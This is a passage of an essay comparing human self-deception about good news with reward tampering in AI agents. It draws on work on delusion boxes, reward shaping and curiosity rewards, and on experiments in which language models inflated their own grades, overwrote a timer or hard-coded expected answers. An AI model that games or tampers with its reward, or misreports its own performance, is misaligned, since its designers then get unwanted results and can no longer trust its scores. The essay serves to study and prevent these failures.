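Relying on choices also has a problem, because people may choose differently once they have deceived themselves. Kimball and Willis judge mistaken choices by what the person would choose with full information and after following the relevant reasoning. By that test, the answer depends on whether the person would still want the false memory if they knew exactly what it would do, not on whether they are content once deceived.

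Someone who values elation might well want it. But people also want things that a feeling can't give them. Kimball and Willis count events after a person's death as part of lifetime utility if the person cares about them. A grandparent who wants the family to flourish doesn't get that just by believing it will.

### The signal or what it reports

In *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, JGWeissman (2010) describes an artificial agent with the same problem. Suppose the agent can either make the world worth 60, or let it fall to 10 while tricking itself into believing it is worth 90. A careless programmer might tell the agent to choose the action after which it will calculate the highest utility. The agent expects to calculate 90 after the trick and 60 after the real improvement, so it chooses the trick.

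JGWeissman's correction is to have the agent predict what each action will really do and evaluate those predictions now. The trick then scores 10 and the improvement scores 60.

Both programs contain the same definition of a good world. The careless program maximises its own future reading, much as a person would under Kahneman's standard. The corrected one maximises the true value that the reading is meant to measure, like a person who pursues lifetime utility without elation. An agent that maximised the true value plus $\theta$ times the reading would choose the trick only if $\theta$ were above 1.67.

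JGWeissman adds that a similar problem arises if the agent can change its utility calculation to return high numbers for things that would have happened anyway. This is very close to remembering low expectations, which also makes an ordinary outcome count as a success.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would choose such a trick. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

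$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent itself can write. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

Ring and Orseau's agents are variations on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. No real computer could run AIXI. Their conclusions differ according to what the agent wants, and they argue for most of them without giving full proofs.

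A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of its observations. It therefore sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't even have to be certain that the box exists. If $P$ is the probability that it does, using it is worth at least $P$ per step. Ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward the agent expects without it. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

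$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, the threshold is 67%. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 91%.

A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose the real goal is ten steps away, but three fake observations from a box would be enough to show success. The agent will use the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%.

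A prediction-seeking agent gets utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world keeps surprising it, so it has the box produce perfectly regular observations.

A knowledge-seeking agent gets utility from ruling out possible explanations of its world. It gains little from the box, because it can't learn about the world from output it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will not use the box consistently. Their argument covers a version that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

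Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learning agent to a drug user, except that it can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their real observations with fake ones, so they can no longer observe the world. They think this is closer to what drugs do to people.

An agent with a perfect supply of reward may still interfere with the world. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code either stays intact or turns into a "simpleton" that makes the delusion box show zero. The reinforcement learning agent gets full reward for as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The agents that blind themselves face a harder choice, because they need real information to stay safe.

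In a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the delusion box a precise counterpart of this for reinforcement learning agents. He says he doesn't take methamphetamine because he predicts, from his model of the world, that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, and he judges that prospect by what he values now. JGWeissman's correction follows the same logic.

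### Which part does the agent change?

An agent can also leave its observations alone and change the rule that turns them into reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent really receives. The agent can push the two apart at several points:

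- It can tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number. For instance, it might rewrite the code so that the number is always as high as possible.
- It can tamper with the feedback that trains or corrects the reward function. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a kind of reward function tampering.
- It can tamper with the inputs to the reward function. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

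They illustrate the first two with a simulated room, where the agent should bring diamonds but not rocks to a goal area. The reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. Passing the user corrects this mistake, and standing on special tiles switches the value of a rock or a diamond between +1 and −1.

Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks, and they all fit in the goal area. An agent that passes the user and delivers only the diamond gets an observed reward of 1 per step, the same as the intended reward. If it avoids the user and delivers the two rocks, its observed reward is 2, but the intended reward is −2. If it sets the reward values of both diamonds and rocks to +1 and delivers everything, its observed reward is 3, but the intended reward is −1. An agent that maximises observed reward will therefore change the values.

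Avoiding the user also counts as tampering, because the designer was relying on the user to correct the agent. People do something similar when they avoid the friends they boasted to.

Exploiting a badly written reward function is usually called gaming. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that gets reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and finds that it can do both by turning in circles. The robot hasn't interfered with its reward process. The boundary between gaming and tampering isn't sharp, though, and Everitt and colleagues describe tampering with inputs as a special kind of gaming.

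The ways in which people manipulate their news roughly match these categories:

| What a person does | What an artificial agent does | Part of the reward process |
|---|---|---|
| Screens their news | Alters its observations | Inputs |
| Remembers a lower expectation | Lowers a stored baseline | Reward function, or its inputs |
| Takes false credit | Assigns its own grades | Feedback |
| Takes a drug that mimics elation | Overwrites its reward | Reward function |

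Screening news is the least similar to reward tampering. When Ann filtered her email until Friday, she delayed true messages but didn't invent false ones. Everitt and colleagues allow for some normal variation in what an agent observes, such as when it turns its head. Ann's filter is closer to that than to their example of an agent that tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera lens.

Lowering a stored baseline changes the reward function if the baseline is a number inside the reward program, but it changes an input if the program looks the baseline up elsewhere, as it would look at a camera image. Readers of Alex Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* disagreed about a similar case, in which an AI had to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer to show zero. One reader thought this looked like changing the reward itself,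 while another thought the timer was an input, like a camera.

False credit is slightly different from generous grading. An agent gets more reward by raising all its own grades, whereas a person has to both take false credit and make excuses for their losses.

### A machine doesn't have to fool itself

A person gains from a false memory only to the extent that they believe it, but reward tampering can work without a false belief. If a reward program subtracts a stored baseline from today's score, an agent that lowers the baseline by 20 raises its reward by 20, even if it knows what it has done.

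The agent could also keep an accurate copy of the old number for making decisions. Everitt and colleagues make the related point that an agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate if it plans with the same observations that determine its reward. That reason disappears if the reward function has a separate source of information.

In this respect, a machine that tampers with its reward is more like the drug user than the person with the false memory. Someone can enjoy a drug's effects while knowing what caused them. So the fact that self-awareness limits self-deception gives little reassurance about machines.

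### Rewards for levels and rewards for changes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward depends on the current state, so an agent that has brought a diamond to the goal area keeps getting reward at every step the diamond stays there. Elation depends on changes in expectations, so a diamond that was already expected to be there would produce none.

Suppose a robot's true score is 50 every day. One designer rewards it for its score. Another rewards it for improvement, which means its score minus a stored baseline, normally the previous day's score. Over ten days, the robot would receive these totals:

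| What the robot does | Reward for its score | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 500 | 0 |
| Makes its score read 100 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Lowers the baseline by 20 each day | 500 | 200 |

Faking the score adds 500 in total if the robot is rewarded for levels, but only 50 if it is rewarded for improvement, because the baseline catches up with the fake score by the second day. To keep gaining reward, the robot would have to fake a higher score each day. Even that would fail if the baseline were a rational forecast, because the forecast would already include the increases. Lowering the baseline adds reward every day if the robot is rewarded for improvement, but adds nothing if it is rewarded for levels.

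The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants good news and finds a delusion box. Setting the box to show the maximum reward would be wonderful news once, because the agent's whole future would look better. After that, the reward would arrive as expected and would no longer be good news. To stay elated, the agent would also have to keep altering its memory so that it remembered expecting less.

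An ordinary learning agent gains nothing by making its prediction errors larger. Suppose it lowers a value estimate from 50 to 30, the outcomes are still worth 50, and it corrects half of its error each time. Its errors are +20, +10 and +5, and its estimate rises to 40, 45 and 47.5. These positive errors only undo the false estimate and don't add to the reward the agent is trying to collect.

Only an agent whose reward depends on changes has a reason to lower its baseline. Designers sometimes build such agents, for example by rewarding progress or surprise.

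### Whose purpose does it defeat?

Everitt and colleagues define tampering as breaking a condition that the agent's designer assumed would hold, for instance that nobody will rewrite the reward function. A mathematical description of the agent and its environment alone therefore can't show whether the agent is tampering. In the diamond room, for example, the tiles are ordinary tiles until someone specifies that they set the reward.

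Nobody designed human elation with a task in mind. It may have an evolved function that false elation would disturb, but people needn't serve that function. Kimball and Willis similarly think it makes sense for people to exploit baseline mood, whatever it evolved for, just as people exploit a taste for nuts and ripe fruit by making cheesecake. If someone wants elation and gets it without giving up too much for it, they have gained by their own standard.

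An artificial agent can benefit from tampering while its designer loses. The agent in the diamond room triples its observed reward by changing the values, but the designer gets two unwanted rocks. So even if tampering benefits the agent, by whatever standard of gain, it isn't necessarily a good outcome.

Tampering may also defeat the agent's own purpose. If the agent evaluates the real effects of its actions, as JGWeissman's corrected program does, faking its observations is a mistake by its own standards, but an agent that maximises the reading achieves its goal by faking them.

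### Does training with reward produce an agent that wants reward?

AIXI's successors in Ring and Orseau's paper maximise whatever they are defined to maximise, whereas real systems acquire their aims through training. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training a system with reward does not in general make reward its main aim.

He argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it in a learning system. If you go for pizza with friends and enjoy it, the enjoyment strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that your friends are good company or that the pizza shop is nearby. It strengthens thoughts about pleasure only if you were already having them. In the same way, rewarding a robot for putting away rubbish strengthens whatever made it notice and pick up the rubbish, and need not create an interest in reward.

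Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He expects a clever rubbish-collecting robot to avoid seizing control of its own reward button, for the same reason Hibbard gives for avoiding methamphetamine. The robot could foresee that pressing the button would strengthen its interest in pressing buttons, and that it would then collect less rubbish.

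Turner later limited the argument to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which make actions that led to reward more likely without building an explicit model of the environment. He accepts that AIXI would maximise reward, but doubts that real training produces anything like it. The narrower argument could still fail, because even a simple training method could produce a system that learns to plan ahead and uses that ability to pursue reward.

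Human motives support both sides. Turner admits that most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Yet people also avoid drugs that would give them intense pleasure. Hibbard thinks this is because they care about other things. A reader who replied to Turner's later essay thinks people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a poor way to get reward, and expects that many would try wireheading if it worked reliably. A perfectly safe drug would help to separate these explanations, because people who refused it would show that they wanted something besides the feeling.

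In the later essay, Turner distinguishes pursuing the reward signal from taking the unintended shortcuts that people often call reward hacking. A language model that writes the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem is exploiting a badly specified task. This doesn't show that it is pursuing the reward signal. Turner also cites an experiment in which a model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

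But he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a system would not know about reward early in training, when its main aims were forming. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. They may also have learned the stereotype that intelligent AIs pursue reward, and may act on it. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

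Another reader thinks some current models already optimise reward "in some very weak sense", because they try to meet a task's scoring criteria more than its intention, but doubts they would short-circuit the reward itself. A third reader asked why the difference matters if both kinds of system cheat. The reply was that if an AI did pursue the literal signal, its designers would need to give higher priority to protecting the reward process.

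*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to ask when training would favour reasoning about reward. Expected reward on a task is

$$p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the system thinks about reward, $s_R$ is how well it does when it thinks about it, and $s_L$ is how well it does otherwise. Suppose it thinks about reward in 1% of attempts, and scores 0.7 on those attempts and 0.5 on the rest. On a single task, it may learn the task itself before the habit has time to spread. If training includes many different tasks, it has to learn each one separately, whereas working out what earns reward might help with all of them.

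In this model, reasoning about reward becomes common once the tasks are varied enough, if it gives an advantage and carries over well between tasks. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the tasks must be. It isn't inevitable, because a system could in principle memorise a good action for every situation. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details too seriously, but reports that such reasoning has emerged in real training without anyone deliberately producing it.

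Reward is also only one of several aims that training might favour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Whether training strengthens a motive also depends on how the system acts on it. *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations*, also from Redwood Research, gives the example of a system that wants to increase the reward number in its log files. If it edits the files but leaves the reward used for training unchanged, the edit would not lead training to strengthen that motive. Likewise, training would directly reinforce a habit of lowering a stored baseline only if the training reward depended on that baseline.

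## Have artificial agents exploited rewards for progress or surprise?

Some training rewards depend on a stored baseline. Designers reward an agent for getting closer to a goal when the goal is so far off that the agent would rarely reach it by trial and error. To encourage exploration, they reward the agent for observing something it didn't expect.

### Rewards for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward whenever it approached the goal and receiving no penalty when it moved away.

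Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a bicycle on a short road. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 each time, and a bicycle that does this for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away from the goal, the round trip earns −2, as it did under the original rewards.

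The slides explain a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ of the world a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in the score:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole journey the scores in between cancel, as successive expectations did over a lifetime of news. All that remains is the score of the starting point. So if $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the extra reward changes it to

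$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also show that any other kind of added reward can change which behaviour is best, unless the designer knows more about the task. They trace some well-known failures of this kind to added rewards that were not differences in potential.

Leaving the discount factor $\gamma$ out of the formula can let an agent gain by going back and forth between states. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and an agent goes from a state with a score of 0.2 to one with a score of 0.6 and back. Under the formula, it receives +0.34 and then −0.42. After discounting, the total is −0.038, the same as if it had waited in the first state for two steps. If the designer leaves out $\gamma$ and rewards the agent with the difference in scores, it receives +0.4 and then −0.4, which discounting reduces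 to −0.36. The agent gains 0.04 on each round trip, so it has a reason to keep going back and forth.

An agent can gain much more if it can lower its score without losing any reward. Suppose a cleaning robot raises the tidiness of a room from 0.2 to 0.6 and earns 0.4. It could then mess the room up and earn another 0.4 by tidying it again. It could also leave the room alone and change the stored score from 0.6 to 0.2, so that the next reading looks like progress of 0.4. Ten rounds of either trick earn 4, whereas tidying the room perfectly from the start earns only 0.8. If the robot lost 0.4 for every reset, it would gain nothing from either trick.

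The bicycle really did retreat, which is equivalent to messing up the room. It exploited a badly written reward without interfering with it. Changing the stored score is tampering, and is equivalent to a person falsely remembering that they expected less than they did.

The best potential is close to the true value of each state, because the agent then needs to look only one step ahead. If the potential is exactly the value $V^*(s)$ of behaving as well as possible from $s$, the agent's whole reward becomes

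$$r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

This is the prediction error, which Daswani and Leike call happiness. An agent that pursued this reward would pursue elation but choose the same actions as one that pursued the original reward, much as in Kimball and Willis's first proposition.

In practice nobody knows $V^*$ in advance. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that using it would be circular, since the designer would need the solution in order to find it, and proposes a "bootstrapped" potential instead. A designer who used the agent's own changing estimates would need to make sure the agent lost reward for each downward revision. Otherwise an estimate that fell from 0.6 to 0.2 between two comparisons would have the same effect as the robot's reset.

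A reward for progress with no such gap has little lasting effect. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent receiving this reward makes the same updates as an agent that gets no extra reward but starts with the potential added to its value estimates.

### Rewards for surprise

Designers who want an agent to explore often reward it for observations it fails to predict. The reward is supposed to disappear as the agent learns, but some observations remain unpredictable however long it watches. An agent watching random static on a television could collect this reward indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy television problem.

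Unlike elation, this reward ignores whether the surprise is good or bad. The size of a surprise is never negative, so surprises don't cancel on average, even for an agent with accurate beliefs. For example, each toss of a fair coin gives one bit of surprise, even to someone who knows the coin is fair.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that such an agent can prefer noise to evidence. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the machine's display off. Play keeps the display on, showing digits and colours according to a random rule the agent already knows.

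At startup, each choice brings two bits of surprise on average. After that, the active display brings another bit every second step, while the inactive one brings none. If the agent's reward is its surprise, every optimal policy skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor, so the agent never learns the answer to the one question it could have settled at the start. An agent rewarded for rarely seen observations also skips the inspection, at least if the designer adds up the reward over 64 steps or more.

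These results show which behaviour earns the most reward, not what trained agents did. A real learning agent might not find that behaviour, and it might learn something useful while looking for it.

One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions, so that it earns nothing from errors that never shrink, such as those it makes in predicting television static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a reward based on how far the agent's error has fallen, and proves that, under certain conditions, this reward is zero exactly when the agent's model has learned nothing new.

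Another remedy is to reward information. An agent's uncertainty about its next observation has two parts:

$$H(O\mid h) = E\left[H(O\mid z,h)\right] + I(O;Z\mid h).$$

Here $h$ is what the agent has seen so far, $O$ is the next observation, and $Z$ is the hidden state of the world, with $z$ as one possible value. The average on the right is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew $Z$. The last term is the information that $O$ gives about $Z$. Rewarding the agent only for the last term seems to remove the incentive to watch static.

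However, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which sets out this equation, describes a failure it calls "camping on a toy". If the upward face of a die counts as part of the state of the world, the agent gains information from every throw. For a fair six-sided die, each throw provides $\ln 6$, or about 1.79 units of information. The agent could keep throwing the die and collecting reward forever, although it would learn nothing more about dice. Rewarding information about the rules of the world instead of its present state avoids this, because the agent already knows that the die is fair.

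### Can an agent fake knowledge?

Ring and Orseau expected a knowledge-seeking agent to have little use for a delusion box. Laurent Orseau went further in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saying that, unlike rewards, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", since the agent already knows whatever it would put there. *A Possible Solution to Hedonic Recursion in Self-Modifying Agents*, a 2013 post on the blog Consciousness and how it got to be that way, quotes the interview at length.

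The die is not quite a counterexample, because although an agent can throw it without knowing how it will land, Orseau could reply that the result is noise and not knowledge. As Viteri and colleagues point out, Orseau and two colleagues had noticed in 2013 that certain surprise rewards attract agents to noise.

Forgetting is a bigger problem for the claim. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward for each bit it learns, and a card lying face down is equally likely to be red or black. The agent turns the card over and earns 1. If it can then erase its memory of the colour and turn the card back, it can earn 1 again by looking. It learns something true each time, but after the first look it is only relearning what it erased.

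The trick would still work for an agent that knew about it, whereas knowing spoils it for people who play down their old hopes. An agent that knows it has looked at the card a hundred times still can't tell whether the card is red or black, so looking again still provides one bit of information.

An agent that can delete its observations can also keep earning a reward for information about how the world works. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this reward gradually diminishes as observations narrow the agent's beliefs, but deleting observations can widen those beliefs again. Likewise, an agent rewarded for improving its predictions could damage its own model and earn the reward for repairing it.

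Orseau's claim therefore holds only if the agent cannot alter its own memory. A designer could also subtract one unit of reward for each bit the agent forgets. Knowledge would then work like a potential, so a cycle of forgetting and relearning would earn nothing. The blog post objects instead that Orseau's agents cannot change their own goals, and predicts that agents that could would eventually turn back into reward-seekers.

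An agent can also get too much reward for learning without forgetting anything. Suppose the reward is the size of every change in belief, and the agent starts out 50% sure that the card is red. If it looks at the card, its belief moves by 50 percentage points. If it instead gets a hint that moves its belief to 75% or 25%, and then a report that moves it to 95% or 5%, it ends up knowing less. But it gets more reward on average, because the report sometimes reverses the hint.

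| How the agent learns the colour | Average total change in belief | Average total of the squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the card | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Gets the hint, then the report | 0.56 | 0.20 |

Viteri and colleagues find the same fault in rewards for belief movement: a series of small updates can earn more reward while revealing less. They prove that rewards based on squared changes in belief, or on information in the technical sense, always favour better evidence if the agent doesn't discount future rewards, the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each some chance. Squaring works because a rational agent's squared changes add up, on average, to the reduction in its uncertainty, however many steps the evidence arrives in.

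### An agent that looks for pleasant surprises

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent much closer to Kimball and Willis's person who values elation. It chooses its own goals, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever it is at the goal it has chosen. If it chose goals by the total reward they would bring, it would pick the nearest easy goal again and again. So Gershman has it choose by expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the prediction errors it can expect on the way:

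$$U(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t\right] = V(s) - \hat V(s).$$

Each $\delta_t$ is a prediction error. Most of the terms cancel, leaving the true value $V$ of pursuing the goal minus the agent's estimate $\hat V$ of that value. The agent is therefore drawn to goals that will turn out better than it expects. Once it has learned how to reach the end of a maze, the maze offers no more pleasant surprises, so the agent looks for another goal.

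Gershman wants the agent's standard for choosing goals to be "hard to game by self-deception", and gives two reasons why this one is. If the agent made everything rewarding, its estimates would rise until the prediction error fell to zero. If it learned more slowly to keep its errors large, it would get less reward. Both points are right, but neither covers an agent that lowers its estimates.

| What the agent does | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error |
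|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a goal it underrates | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Learns the goal's true value | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Makes every state rewarding, and learns this | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lowers its estimate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10. Lowering the estimate from 0.6 to 0.2 adds 0.4 to what the agent is trying to maximise, just as the robot gained 0.4 by resetting its tidiness score.

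Gershman's formula leaves this out because it assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or changes only slowly, while the agent adds up its errors. This is reasonable if the agent can't directly change its own estimates. If it can, the result depends on when the sum starts. If the sum starts before the agent lowers its estimate, the drop counts as −0.4 and cancels the later gain, like the dismay of someone who decides to expect less. If the sum starts afterwards, it omits the drop, so the gain remains.

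The manipulation needn't harm the agent's decisions either. The agent could subtract the same amount from every estimate, so that the best state still had the highest one, whereas Daswani and Leike's pessimist has the same estimate for every state. The agent would have to repeat the subtraction as learning corrected its estimates, and each time it could become interested in the same maze again. Gershman introduced expected prediction error partly to prevent such loops.

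He also describes an agent that cares about both value and surprise. It maximises

$$V(s) - (1-\alpha)\hat V(s),$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 for an agent that seeks only surprise to 1 for one that seeks only value. Lowering the estimate by 0.4 now gains $0.4(1-\alpha)$. If doing so costs 0.05 of real value, it is worthwhile for any $\alpha$ below 0.875. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may have different values of $\alpha$, and that these determine how susceptible they are to self-deception. That fits the calculation, and it also means that the agent is easy to tempt unless it cares about little besides value.

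Animals may sometimes give up real rewards for good news. Gershman describes an experiment in which pigeons could choose an option that always led to a reward, or one that did so half the time. With the uncertain option, a green or red light showed in advance whether the reward was coming. The pigeons preferred this option only when the lights were informative, even though it gave them half as much reward. Gershman suggests that they underestimate a delayed reward, so the green light is a pleasant surprise. With accurate expectations they would gain nothing on average from the lights, so his explanation works only if the pigeons stay too pessimistic.

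Nobody has yet turned Gershman's proposal into a full working algorithm, so its loophole is still a prediction. Simpler programs already use similar rewards. Gershman cites a 2007 system by Massimiliano Schembri and colleagues, in which a "selector" chose which of several learning modules would control the agent. During an early exploratory phase, the selector's reward was the prediction error of the module it chose, so it learned to pick modules that were about to improve.

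### Language models rewarded for getting closer to an answer

Developers often train language models on problems that take many steps but reward only the final answer, so the model gets little indication of which steps helped. Several recent methods therefore reward changes in how close the model seems to be to the answer.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) does this with a potential. A second model estimates the chance that the reasoning so far will lead to a correct answer, and the potential is the logarithm of that chance. Suppose the chance goes from 10% to 40%, falls to 20% after a mistake, and then rises to 80%. The rewards, which are the changes in the potential, are +1.39, −0.69 and +1.39, for a total of 2.08. A model that went straight from 10% to 80% would get the same total, so a model gains nothing by making a mistake and correcting it.

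*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also rewards differences in potential, but has a language model write the functions that measure progress on each part of a task. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) rewards reasoning steps that reduce uncertainty about the correct answer and can give negative rewards to steps that increase it. In all three methods, the model can lose reward by undoing progress.

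Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, chose not to charge for losses. They trained two small versions of the language model Qwen3 to play Twenty Questions, in which the player has to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After every answer they measured $b_t$, the probability that the model itself gave to the secret word. The reward for that turn included

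$$\lambda\,\max\left(\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\,0\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the belief reward. The model gained when its belief in the right word rose and lost nothing when the belief fell. Other parts of the reward depended on finding the word and penalised extra turns and repeated questions.

As with the bicycle's reward, a model could earn this reward repeatedly for the same progress. If its belief went from 10% to 40%, back to 10% and up to 40% again, it would be rewarded for the rise twice. But the models did not end up doing this. They became better at the game, and they asked fewer questions and repeated themselves less than models that Auzina and colleagues trained without the belief reward.

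| Version of Qwen3 | Games won before reinforcement learning | After training without the belief reward | After training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the belief reward, because the rival method also gave every turn in a game the same credit. Still, the results show that a one-way reward doesn't always cause circling. The penalties and the limit of 20 questions probably helped. The models also didn't know the secret word, so they couldn't easily plan a question that would make them doubt it, whereas the bicycle agent could undo its progress just by turning around.

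Auzina and colleagues found that ignoring falls in belief gave the most stable training of the methods they tried. They also found that a $\lambda$ of 0.05 or 0.1 worked well, while much larger values harmed training. That could mean the models began to exploit the reward, but a poorly balanced reward can also harm training in other ways.

Their reward also depends on belief in the correct word, which the experimenters know, so the model can't earn it by convincing itself of a wrong one. A reward for certainty in any answer would allow that. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) warns that such a reward may be positive when a model becomes confidently wrong. If the model starts out undecided between two answers and becomes 95% sure of the wrong one, its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so it earns 0.71. The paper's own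 method avoids this by rewarding belief in the right answer, as Auzina and colleagues do.

### Rewards that are not news

Other language models have exploited rewards for how good each step looks, whether or not it brings them closer to an answer. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model rewarded with the sum of the scores another model gave its steps. Steps that only planned or reflected scored higher than attempts at a solution, so the trained model kept thinking without solving the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists related faults, such as meaningless repetition and correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning.

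A poorly chosen baseline caused the opposite problem in the same experiments. The training method subtracted an average score at every step, so long answers lost more than short ones. For example, if two answers each have a total score of 1 and the baseline is 0.3 per step, a five-step answer ends up at −0.5 and a one-step answer at +0.7. The trained model began to answer in one step. In a true comparison with expectations, the baseline subtracted at one step would have been added at the step before, so the number of steps would have made no difference.

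The clearest experiment on tampering also used a reward that was not news. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds under each of three conditions. In the first, the reward was an outside measure of the model's performance. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward.

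When grades set the reward, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, but its score on the outside measure stayed near 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward, Llama scored about 0.20 on it. The gap between grade and performance was about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews, where right answers are easier to recognize.

Only part of that gap came from the incentive. When grades had no effect on the reward, the models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, though they overrated their work in the other two tasks hardly at all. Comparing the two conditions isolates the effect of the incentive, because the models graded themselves in both and only the link to the reward differed.

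A model that inflates its own grades doesn't always stop doing the work. Llama mostly gave up on its tasks, but Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while grading itself too generously. Africa and Ting tested only two fairly small models on simple tasks, and a grade is an unusually easy part of the reward process to control.

A self-assigned grade of 1 earns a reward of 1 however often the model has awarded it before, so a model rewarded this way has no reason to lower its expectations. Training did depend on news, however. Africa and Ting compared each reward with a running average of recent rewards, and used the difference to decide how strongly to reinforce what the model had done. At first a top grade was well above the average, so training strongly reinforced it. Once the average had caught up, another top grade had almost no effect, but an honest low grade would have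 fallen below the average, and training would have discouraged it. Grade inflation could therefore persist after top grades were no longer news.

In most cases where artificial agents have interfered with their scoring, they made a result look better than it was and did not need to remember having expected less. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The AI that overwrote its timer also changed a score, not the expectation against which the score was judged.

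## What would remove the incentive?

An agent can gain by manipulating its perception of news if it controls its own memory, forecasts or explanations. Designers can remove the incentive by taking that control away or by building an agent that gains nothing from a false comparison.

### A record the agent can't alter

A person who writes down before a prize draw that they expect 50 will find it hard to remember afterwards that they expected 30. A designer can do the same for a learning program by storing a frozen copy of its value estimate where the program can't change it. Either record blocks the false memory, provided the agent has to use it, but the stored forecast goes out of date.

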